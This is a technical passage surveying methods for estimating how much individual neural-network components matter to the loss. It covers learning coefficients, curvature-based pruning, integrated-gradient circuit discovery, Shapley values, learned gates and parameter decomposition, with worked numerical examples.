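*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) sets γ to 200 and nβ to 30. In a flat direction, only the pull towards the trained weights, whose strength is γ, restrains the samples, and their typical displacement is 1/√200, or about 0.07. The displacement is smaller in a direction where the loss curves upwards. With these settings, samples in the well would stay where the quadratic and quartic terms are of similar size, and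 the estimate of λ would be about 0.004. That is close to zero, the value for a weight that never matters, yet removing this weight raises the loss by 1.01.

The samples can travel far in total but only a little in any single direction, like the random noise that Kiselev and Grabovoy added to a transformer's weights. A head in Wang and colleagues' model has about 33,000 weights, so if every direction were flat, the samples would typically be about 13 away from w*, but only about 0.07 away along any one direction. If the head's output weights had a norm of 5, removing them would move the weights about 70 times as far along that direction as a typical sample does. A low learning coefficient is therefore evidence that the network tolerates many small random changes to a head, which is weaker than evidence that it tolerates losing the head.

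### Learning coefficients of attention heads

Wang and colleagues estimated λ for individual heads by letting only one head's weights vary at a time. They did this at many points during the training of a transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no neurons. Heads that ended up with similar functions had similar curves of λ over training. In the second layer, heads with a high final λ had memorised many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. Heads with a low λ followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated pattern or closing a bracket.

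Flatness also depended on the text used to measure it. Two heads that continue repeated patterns had almost the same λ on the general training data, but one had a clearly higher λ on code. When Wang and colleagues ablated that head, the most affected predictions involved more punctuation and special characters. A curvature or flatness score computed on general text can therefore miss a component that matters for one kind of input.

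They also compared λ with ablation, replacing each head's output with its output on another input. Ranking the heads by λ at the end of training gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the resulting loss change. Ranking by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues gave a similar order. This is encouraging for ranking, but it covers 16 heads in one small model, and similar rankings don't show whether λ predicts the size of the loss change. There were exceptions, such as one head in the first layer that had much higher ablation scores than the others through much of training, although its λ followed a similar curve to theirs.

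Wang and colleagues trust only the ranking of their estimates, because they can't check the values in a transformer. The theory also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which is unlikely during training. Counting flat directions with the Hessian was even harder, because they had to choose a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, and the eigenvalues showed no clear gap to suggest one. One version used a threshold of 500, when the largest eigenvalue was about 5,000. At that threshold, a direction with curvature 100 counts as flat, although a step of 0.1 along it would raise the loss by 0.5.

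Later research on the coefficient has mostly addressed its theory and whole networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds for small networks at the most degenerate points, which an earlier formula did not cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the coefficient as a measure of effective complexity that can separate models with similar training losses. Both treat λ as a property of a neighbourhood of weights, but predicting an ablation requires the loss at one point, which may lie well outside that neighbourhood.

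### Using degeneracy to interpret networks

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that flat directions also make networks harder to understand. If many weights can change without changing what the network computes, looking at the weights one by one mixes relevant structure with arbitrary results of training. They propose rewriting each layer in new coordinates, called the interaction basis, which drops the directions in which the activations never vary and those that have no influence on the output.

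The average loss can stay the same when a change lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others, so their argument needs a stricter definition of flatness. They replace the training loss with the squared distance between the changed network's outputs and the original ones, or with the KL divergence for language models. Both have their minimum at the trained weights, even if training never converged. Near-zero curvature of the KL divergence is therefore better evidence that a component is irrelevant than near-zero curvature of the label loss.

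Even so, they warn that a zero eigenvalue doesn't prove that a direction is free. Flat directions can also interact. The loss w₁²w₂² at (0, 0) doesn't change if either weight moves alone, but it rises to 1 if both move by 1, which is a smooth form of redundancy. The interaction basis uses an approximation to the Hessian to choose what to drop, so it can't rule out such cases. In follow-up experiments, some of the same researchers found the approach useful on toy models but much less useful on language models.

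### Removing low-curvature parts of a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, deleted low-curvature directions from the 7-billion-weight language model OLMo-2. They estimated the curvature with K-FAC on about 20 million tokens, using labels drawn from the model. This let them write each weight matrix as a sum of components, each with its own estimated curvature. In two weight matrices in each of three late layers, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest without retraining the model.

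The damage depended on the task.

| Kind of task | Share of the original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, accuracy on one set of harder test questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On factual recall, it kept almost all of its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%.

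Merullo and colleagues attribute the pattern to averaging. A direction that matters for only a few examples can be sharply curved on those examples and still flat on average, because moving along it doesn't change the loss on the rest. Suppose the loss has no gradient or higher-order terms along some direction, and its curvature there is 1 on one example in a thousand and 0 on the others. A step of 1 raises the average loss by 0.0005, exactly as the second-order approximation predicts, but it raises the loss on the one example by 0.5. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) starts from the same observation and searches for weight directions that can be removed on some inputs but not on others.

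Deleting the components raised the model's perplexity on held-out text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of 0.18 nats in average loss. The experiment is poor evidence that higher-order terms caused this increase, because the main results don't compare a predicted loss change with a measured one, and the deleted components together held 40% of the estimated curvature.

Saliency depends on both curvature and size, so ranking components by curvature alone is also a mistake, the opposite of deleting the smallest weights first. A component with curvature 0.01 and size 10 has a saliency of 0.5, and one with curvature 1 and size 0.1 has a saliency of only 0.005, but ranking by curvature would delete the first and keep the second.

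A comparison method casts further doubt on how much the curvature itself explains. Merullo and colleagues also deleted the components with the smallest singular values from some weight matrices, which requires no data and no curvature estimate. At similar perplexity, this reduced exact recitation of memorised training text to 3.0%, compared with 3.4% for the curvature method, and recitation of famous quotations to 17.5%, compared with 16.1%. The curvature method did better on image classifiers.

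### What a near-zero score allows

When a component's gradient and curvature score are both near zero, weakening it slightly should barely change the average loss on the examples used. Claiming the same for full removal needs further support, which can come from the network's structure or from a measurement. If a neuron outputs the same constant on every example, replacing its output with that constant can't change the loss on any of them. Measuring the loss at partial removal can also test the claim. In the nearly flat well, closing the gate halfway raises the loss by 0.065, 26 times the predicted 0.0025. For a single component, though, it is simpler to run the full ablation, which takes no more computation than closing the gate halfway.

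When thousands of components have low scores, a random sample is enough to test the group. If ablating 100 randomly chosen components one at a time never raises the loss by more than the tolerance, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rest would raise it that much. Even a small share of bad cases can seriously harm a pruned network, so the whole group should also be ablated together in one run. Testing separately on different kinds of text, such as arithmetic and code, helps catch components that matter only rarely.

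The order of components within the low-scoring group is unreliable. Suppose the loss for a second weight is 0.02(w − 1)², with no quartic term. Its score is 0.02, twice that of the weight in the nearly flat well, so a pruner would delete the weight in the well first. That deletion raises the loss by 1.01, while deleting the second weight would have raised it by 0.02.

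## Estimating along the path to the ablated network

The weight in the nearly flat well looked harmless because the prediction took its gradient and curvature at the bottom of the well. Gradients from a few points on the way to removal give a much better estimate. With a gate, the loss change is exactly the integral of the slope over the path:

L(0) − L(1) = −∫₀¹ L′(α) dα.

The quadratic prediction assumes constant curvature, so it approximates the slope L′(α) with a straight line. In the two-label example, the slope is −0.072 at the intact network, and the line reaches −0.355 at α = 0, where the true slope is −2. Sampling the true slope along the path avoids this assumption. For the nearly flat well, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of four equal segments of the path gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.98, compared with a measured rise of 1.01 and a quadratic prediction of 0.01.

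We can do the same for the two-label example. The second-order steps in the table recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each part of the path, as in Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction.

| Estimate | Backward passes | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the intact network | 1 | 0.072 |
| One second-order step (the quadratic prediction) | 2 | 0.213 |
| Two second-order steps | 4 | 0.520 |
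| Four second-order steps | 8 | 0.636 |
| One gradient, at α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.477 |
| Average of the gradients at α = 1 and α = 0 | 2 | 1.036 |
| Four midpoint gradients | 4 | 0.665 |
| Four Gauss–Legendre gradients | 4 | 0.675 |
| Measured | 0 | 0.675 |

Four midpoint gradients estimate the ablation's effect more accurately than four second-order steps and take half as many backward passes. A second-order step extrapolates from one end of its part of the path, while a midpoint gradient is too small for one half and too large for the other, and these errors largely cancel. The Gauss–Legendre rule uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, and its error here is below 0.0001. It is this accurate because the curve is smooth, which may not be true of real networks.

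### Finite differences and kinks

A finite difference estimates curvature from two gradients instead of a second derivative. At the gate, it is

(L′(1) − L′(1 − h)) / h,

where h is the distance between the two points. A tiny h gives the curvature at the intact network. A large h gives the secant curvature, which is the average curvature between the two points. Putting the secant curvature with h = 0.5 into the quadratic prediction gives −L′(0.5), so the result is just the single gradient at the middle of the path, 0.477. With h = 1, it is the average of the two end gradients, 1.036. That version is pointless for a single component, because computing the gradient at α = 0 means running the ablated network, and that run already gives the exact answer.

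A secant can capture bends that the Hessian does not. The function max(0, x) has a kink at x = 0 but zero curvature on either side, so the Hessian at x = 1 gives no information about the kink. The slope is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so the secant curvature between them is 0.5. For a step from 1 to −1, the gradient alone predicts a fall of 2. Adding the secant curvature term, ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1, reduces the predicted fall to 1, which is the true value.

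The correction is exact here only because the kink lies in the middle of the step. In the earlier example of a neuron whose removal switches on ReLU(3 − 4α), the loss rises by 3 and the quadratic prediction is 0. A secant over the whole step gives 2, and a single gradient at α = 0.5 gives 4. Averaging the gradients at four midpoints gives the correct value of 3, because three of the four points lie beyond the kink.

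Kinks also affect much shorter steps. In *Curvature in the Looking-Glass*, Duersch, Catanach and colleagues (2024) moved every weight of the image network ResNet18 randomly up or down by 0.002 and measured the squared change in the gradient, then repeated the measurement at twice the distance. If a Hessian describes how the gradient changes, the squared change grows as the distance to the power 2, so doubling the distance quadruples it. During 40 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, the measured exponent was below 2 in the parts of the network that ReLUs follow. It stayed at 2 for the last layer's weights, which no ReLU follows.

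They attribute this to ReLUs that switch on or off along the way. Each switch adds a jump to the gradient in a roughly random direction. The number of switches grows in proportion to the distance, and the squares of random jumps add up, so the jumps alone would give an exponent of 1. The measured values between 1 and 2 suggest a mixture of jumps and smooth curvature. A low-order Taylor series can't produce an exponent below 2.

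Under Duersch and colleagues' assumptions, the jumps raise the expected loss by at most an amount proportional to the step length to the power 1.5. Shortening a step a hundredfold divides this bound by 1,000 and the Hessian's term by 10,000, so the jumps can matter relatively more for short steps. To include the jumps, the researchers estimate curvature from ordinary gradients. They multiply the change in each weight's gradient by the sign of that weight's displacement, divide by the distance and average over random displacements. This gives the diagonal of a Hessian averaged over the neighbourhood. Their experiment used short random steps in all weights at once, so it doesn't measure the error from ablating a whole neuron. The results do suggest that a ReLU network's curvature depends on the distance over which it is measured.

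### When an estimate saves compute

For a single component, an estimate along the path takes more compute than an exact measurement, as does an estimate with a curvature term. Four gradients take four forward and four backward passes, while the exact measurement takes one forward pass.

One backward pass at the intact weights gives the gradients for every component, because all the paths start there. Further along, the paths separate. Halving the strength of one head gives a different network from halving the strength of another, so each network needs its own passes.

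Zhang and colleagues timed this on Gemma-2-9B. Integrating the gradient along a separate path for each of 256 neurons took about 147 seconds with eight points, longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly. Using four points took about 73 seconds and gave practically the same error.

### Moving all components together

Components can share passes along the path if they all move at once, but a component's score may then differ from the effect of removing it alone. Take the two components in series with the loss 1 − ab, where a and b are their gates. If only a moves, the slope with respect to a is −1 throughout, and the integral gives 1, the exact effect of removing that component. If both gates move together, the slope with respect to a is −α, and the integral gives 0.5. The table compares this with the two redundant components that each add 4 to the correct logit.

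| Components | Measured rise, one removed | Score of each on the shared path | Measured rise, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0.018 | 0.346 | 0.693 |

On the shared path, the scores add up to the effect of removing both components, and each component gets half. That score, 0.346, is almost 20 times too large as a prediction of a single ablation, but it reveals the redundancy, which exactly ablating either component alone would not. Whether it counts as an error depends on what the researcher wants to know.

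Integrated gradients multiplies the change in an input by the average gradient along a straight path from a baseline to that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in 2017 to score a network's inputs, such as pixels. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted it to circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. Their method, EAP-IG, scores edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another's input. Testing every edge in GPT-2 small exactly would take 32,491 runs, one per edge.

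EAP-IG uses two inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one that has a different correct answer. It blends their token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words) in five proportions and computes the gradients for each blend. An edge's score is the difference in the sending component's output between the two inputs, times the average gradient at the receiving component's input. Scoring all the edges together takes five forward and five backward passes, plus the runs that record the activations.

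The blended path also lets us use the KL divergence as the output measure, because its gradient is zero at the clean input but not at the blended ones.

Hanna and colleagues tested a circuit by replacing the activations on all edges outside it with those from the corrupted input. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between clean and corrupted performance that the circuit recovers. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from ordinary first-order scores. EAP-IG raised faithfulness by about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and by at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital. On subject–verb agreement, the first-order circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching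 soon passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores were poor predictions of the effects measured by exact patching. At best, its errors were smaller than the first-order errors by a tiny fraction of their size. Its linear correlation with the exact effects was higher, above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking than the first-order ranking did. It was better at identifying the most important edges only for roughly the top 50. EAP-IG is therefore a way to choose a circuit, but its scores shouldn't replace measured loss changes.

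EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by a component's total change, but the component's output needn't move in a straight line as the input moves between clean and corrupted. Using more points can't remove the resulting error. Using few points adds another error. EAP-IG's five points include the clean input but not the corrupted one, and the same spacing on the gate gives 0.495 in the two-label example, while five midpoints give 0.669.

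The location of the points seemed to matter less for faithfulness. Three points did about as well as 50, although Hanna and colleagues cite a recommendation to use 20 to 300 for an accurate integral. They suggest that circuit discovery may not need an accurate integral, or that the clean and corrupted activations lie close together. Averaging the gradients at the two ends matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

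They also tried two other paths. Interpolating the activations of one layer at a time, a method from sparse-feature research, took longer but gave similar circuits. Interpolating all activations at once in a single pass gave less faithful circuits on every task except the one involving names.

Zhang and Wang list *EAP-GP* (2025), which targets flat regions where gradients vanish, among the rules that improve faithfulness. They also cite a 2026 variance analysis of EAP-IG by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, which finds that the circuits are unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. The method therefore needs to be run again on resampled prompts before anyone bases an explanation on a circuit found with one set.

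### Integrated gradients for pruning

In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to pruning image networks. They shrink a neuron's weights repeatedly by a fixed factor, such as 0.95, and compute the gradient of the network's output at each size. The neuron's score is the sum, over these sizes, of the norm of its weights times the norm of the gradient. They plotted the gradients for a few randomly chosen neurons in ResNet-56, and some rose sharply as the weights shrank. A score computed from the intact weights alone would have marked those neurons as safe to remove.

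The score can't predict a loss change, because it multiplies lengths and ignores directions. If the gradient is perpendicular to the weights all along the path, shrinking the weights doesn't change the output, but the score can still be large. For a single output, the full integral of the product of the lengths is an upper limit on how much the output can change. Each path shrinks one neuron's weights, so the method needs separate gradients for each neuron at each scale of its weights. It also recomputes all the scores in a layer after each removal.

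Yvinec and colleagues compared criteria for pruning ResNet-56, which classified 93.46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before pruning.

| Criterion | 75% of weights removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Gradient size | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Weight size times gradient size | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| The same product, summed along the path | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

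Integration raised accuracy by 2.5 points with 85% of the weights removed. With 90% removed, the network was usable with integration and no better than chance without it. But it is unclear how much of this is due to the score. The paper labels the comparison as having no retraining, yet elsewhere it gives the same 85.38% as the accuracy after 1,000 retraining steps interleaved with pruning. If only some rows of the last column include retraining, the comparison there is unfair.

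### Treating one nonlinear step exactly

One can avoid sampling the whole path by computing the nonlinear step that causes the most error exactly and using a slope for the rest. Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, does this for the attention softmax. In the earlier example, lowering an attention score from 6 to −2 cut the attention weight by 0.878, but the slope gave a cut of only 0.020. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of attention weight lost. The plain first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.010. AtP* recomputes the softmax, multiplies the true drop in weight by the gradient with respect to the attention weight, and gets 0.439.

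For patched queries, this only requires combining the queries from one run with the keys from the other. Keys are harder, because each key affects the attention at every later position, and recomputing every softmax for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the text's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that a change in one key changes only one score in each softmax. If the weight on that key was w and its score changes by Δ, the new weight is

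w′ = 1/(1 + exp(−ln(w/(1 − w)) − Δ)),

and all the other weights grow or shrink by the factor (1 − w′)/(1 − w). For weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, lowering the first score by 2 gives 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. With this shortcut, the correction takes no more time than attention itself.

Kramár and colleagues found that this correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components when they gave a 12-billion-parameter model a prompt that asks for the country of a city. Their other change, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, helped most with neurons whose direct and indirect effects cancel. Two of the three neurons whose estimates it improved most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

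They measured the gain by how many forward passes it takes to find the most important components, and did not show how closely the estimates match the true sizes of the effects. The softmax correction also applies only to patched queries and keys. If an ablation removes a head's whole output, the estimate still uses linear approximations to the softmaxes of later heads. For neurons, the improvement can be negligible. When Zhang and colleagues used the layer-blocking estimates to decide which neurons of Gemma-2-9B to measure exactly, the error fell from 1.292% to 1.286% on the task with names.

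*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the slopes instead. Like attribution patching, it takes one backward pass, but it treats parts of the network as constants during that pass, including the attention weights and the scale in each normalisation step. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and RelP holds this factor fixed. The resulting coefficient is the slope of the secant from the origin to the point on the curve.

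At x = −0.75, the GELU outputs −0.170 and its slope is 0.0008, so the gradient predicts almost no change from setting its input to zero. The fixed factor is 0.227, and multiplying it by the step of 0.75 gives the true change of 0.170. The fixed-factor estimate is exact for a step to zero, but not for a step to the neuron's value on another input, which is the kind of patch RelP's experiments use.

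Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompts with names, in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. RelP matched exact patching more closely, especially for the residual stream and for the outputs of MLP layers, which contain the neurons. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the linear correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the other method. On subject–verb agreement in a small model, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less compute.

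A high linear correlation doesn't show that the estimates have the right size. Also, because RelP fixes the attention weights, it gives a score of zero to any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, whereas AtP* handles the queries and keys exactly. RelP therefore suits components that mostly change what later layers read rather than where they attend.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

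Measuring some components exactly can also improve the estimates for the rest. The single-prompt correction described earlier shifts every unmeasured estimate by the median error of a sample. Zhang and colleagues measure 64 neurons in a layer for this correction, and use another 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

Shifting by the median rather than the mean matters because a few errors are far larger than the rest. Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.42, for a total of 0.60. Shifting the estimates by the median, 0.05, reduces the total absolute error to 0.41, while shifting them by the mean, 0.12, leaves it at 0.60. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tried.

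A common shift helps only if the errors mostly have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations. The shift gave 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best possible common shift. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of the neurons in a layer, the method lowered the error by 14% to 18% compared with spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates.

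The first-order estimates were already good on the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, where their errors added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total effects. The correction reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2% and took one to three seconds per layer. Integrating over the separate paths of 256 neurons left errors of 0.9% to 1.8%, because the remaining neurons kept their uncorrected estimates.

How much time the correction saves depends on the accuracy required and the task. On the task with names, bringing the average error below 1% took 16.4 seconds per layer by measuring the effects with the largest estimates (2,416 measurements) and 2.1 seconds with the correction. On subject–verb agreement, 32 measurements were enough and took 0.4 seconds, while the correction took 1.25 seconds. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error only to 1.2%.

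The correction across prompts used 1,600 exact measurements. It worked well for facts but made the estimates worse for names in one model. Using averages of the measured effects in place of the corrected estimates gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error, so even a rough estimate on every prompt is worth keeping. Where the correction helped, it is projected to break even on its measurements after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, measuring the heads with the largest estimates is better.

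## Estimating importance by random masking

Random masking needs only the loss, whereas path methods need a gradient at every point they sample. It switches off a random subset of components, or scales them by random amounts, runs the network, and repeats this many times to estimate how much each component matters. Because it uses no derivative at the intact weights, it can find effects even when the loss is flat around the intact network.

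In the earlier example, two redundant components have gates a and b, and the loss is 1 − min(1, a + b). Neither the derivatives nor single ablations reveal that the loss depends on these components, but random masking does. Suppose we keep each component independently with probability 0.5. The loss is 1 if both are removed and 0 in the other three equally likely cases. The average loss is 0 with the first component and 0.5 without it, so its score is the difference, 0.5. The second component gets the same score.

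### Regression on random subsets

A regression extends this to many components. Let rᵢ be 1 if a mask removes component i and 0 otherwise. The regression fits the measured losses with c + Σᵢ bᵢrᵢ. Adding a cross term bᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ for each pair lets the fit represent dependence between components. The table gives both fits for the redundant pair.

| Components kept | Measured loss | Fit without cross term | Fit with cross term |
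|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The fit without a cross term is wrong by 0.25 on every mask. The fit with a cross term is exact, with coefficients of 0 on the single terms and 1 on the cross term. In a real network, we can check how far to trust the fit by measuring the loss on masks that the regression did not use.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the simple fit has 145 unknowns, and every run helps to estimate all of them. Including all pairs raises the number to 10,441. Noise is the larger problem. Suppose each mask removes each head with probability ½, and the residual loss after the fit has a standard deviation of 0.3. After 1,000 masks, the typical error of each bᵢ is 0.019, which is too large to detect a head whose effect is 0.01. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 360,000 masks.

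### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the components in the set S remain. With n components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S of other components, |S| is the size of the set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. An equivalent recipe is to remove the components one by one in random order, record how much performance drops when component i goes, and average over all orders. In the redundant pair, whichever component goes second causes the whole drop of 1, so each has a value of ½.

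*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made it practical to estimate Shapley values for the filters of image networks. The method replaces a removed filter's output with the filter's mean output and does not retrain the network.

1. Draw a random order of all filters and remove them in that order, recording the drop in performance at each removal.
2. Stop once performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining drops as zero.
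3. Update each filter's average drop and a confidence interval around it.
4. Draw a new order, but measure only the filters whose interval still contains the k-th largest value. When no such filter is left, the top k are known.

Stopping early and skipping settled filters each cut the work roughly tenfold. On a network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, while the selective version took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

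Ghorbani and Zou then scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image network with 74% accuracy. Removing the 10 highest-valued filters cut its accuracy to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. They also scored the filters on recognising one class at a time. On the four classes they show, removing the highest-valued filters did more damage than removing the filters with the largest single-ablation effects, as one would expect if filters depend on one another.

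A filter's Shapley value is a poor estimate of the effect of removing only that filter. The values of all the filters add up to roughly the network's accuracy, so the average value in Inception-v3 is about 0.004 percentage points, regardless of how much removing a single filter would change the accuracy.

### Gates trained by gradient descent

Instead of sampling masks blindly, one can train them. The aim is a set of gates that keeps the loss low while leaving few gates open. Counting open gates gives no useful gradient, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. Louizos and colleagues solved this in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) with a random gate that they call the hard concrete. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the sampling rule, here with θ for the trained parameter:

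s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + θ)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ)).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fixed numbers γ < 0 and ζ > 1 stretch s beyond that range, and clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1, β = 2/3 and θ = 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and in between in the rest. Raising θ to 3 makes the gate exactly 1 in 80% of draws and exactly 0 in 1%.

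The probability that a gate is open is sigmoid(θ − β ln(−γ/ζ)). Training minimises the average loss under sampled gates plus λ times the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of these probabilities. Both terms have gradients with respect to θ.

Louizos and colleagues used the gates to train sparse networks. In circuit discovery, researchers freeze the network's weights, attach a gate to each head, neuron or weight, and train only the gates so that the masked network still performs one task. The components whose gates stay open form the circuit.

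In the redundant pair, the training objective is λ if one component is kept, 2λ if both are kept, and 1 if neither is. For any λ below 1, training should close one gate and leave the other open. Which gate closes depends on the starting values and the random draws. A closed gate doesn't show that its component is useless, because training finds one sufficient set of components and doesn't measure each component's effect.

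Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, note that learned masks also tend to be the same for every input, and often rely on the assumption that the network's working parts are known units such as single weights.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition learns the components as well as the masks. It writes the list of all weights as a sum, w = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, and trains the components so that the network needs only a few of them on each input.

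For example, a toy model compresses five inputs into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has two rows and five columns. Few inputs are active at once, and a column of W doesn't matter when its input is inactive. A good decomposition therefore has five components, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisations such as the singular value decomposition give at most two components, because W has rank 2.

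*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it scores every component by the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights, multiplied by the component. It adds up only the k highest-scoring components and trains the sum to reproduce the original output. A second loss makes all the components add up to the original weights, and a third keeps each component low-rank and confined to few layers.

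In the five-input model, each column of W had a matching component that pointed in almost the same direction but was about 11% too short. The method also worked on a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. To test that result, Braun and colleagues ablated random halves of the components. The output barely changed when the ablated half excluded the components responsible for the active inputs, and changed a lot when it included them. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them sometimes did damage that their scores did not predict.

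Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replace the method partly because each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so splitting 67 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 670 billion numbers. The user also has to choose k, the number of components needed per input, and the results were very sensitive to that choice.

The third reason is that the gradient score is a first-order prediction and fails in the same ways. In the redundant pair, both components have a slope of zero, so the method could drop both and lose the output entirely. It would then train the components it had selected to make up for the missing output, so errors in the scores would lead to errors in the components.

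### Random amounts in place of gradient scores

Stochastic parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. This takes far less memory, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. For every subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

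m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0.2, the mask is a random number between 0.2 and 1. The output should stay the same for every such mask, and the random draws test this a few masks at a time.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents;
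- the difference between the original output and the output with every layer masked;
- the same difference with only one layer masked at a time, which is less noisy;
- the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, which pushes the importances towards zero.

Without the last loss, the predictor could set every g to 1 and never mask anything. One random draw per training step was enough. Almost every subcomponent receives a gradient on every input, so training can correct an importance that is wrongly zero, whereas the earlier method gave no gradient to components outside the top k.

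The table shows the length of the recovered columns relative to the true length, so 1 is ideal. Two of the models have an extra identity matrix in the middle, which the network uses on every input.

| Toy model | Gradient scores | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden numbers | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden numbers | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, extra identity matrix | failed | 0.992 |
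| 40 inputs, extra identity matrix | failed | 1.031 |

In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, random masking found one subcomponent per function in the weights that feed the neurons. It kept the neurons' output weights as a single block that every input uses, whereas the gradient method had split them into 100 pieces, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of k. Random masking also worked on versions with two and three layers, although those results varied with the random seed.

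Ablating a component with importance 0 can still have an effect in some contexts. If both redundant components had g = 0, random masks would raise the loss by 1/6 on average, because the two masks often add up to less than 1. The loss stays at 0 for every mask as long as the two importances add up to at least 1. Under that condition, the penalty with p = 2 is smallest when both importances are ½, and with p below 1 it is smallest when one is 1 and the other is 0. Ablating only the component with importance 1 would still not raise the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about self-repair, noting that the network may compute its output even without a subcomponent that counts as important.

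### Masks chosen to do damage

Random masks test average behaviour and can miss rare combinations of ablations. Suppose 50 subcomponents with importance 0 each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1, so that they cancel in the intact network. Uniform random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.29. A mask that keeps the first 50 and drops the other 50 shifts it by 5.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method from toy networks to small transformers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a whole four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found that after training with random masks alone, some permitted masks still gave outputs worse than random. They therefore added a loss on masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. They also added a loss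 that penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which discourages merging two unrelated functions into one subcomponent.

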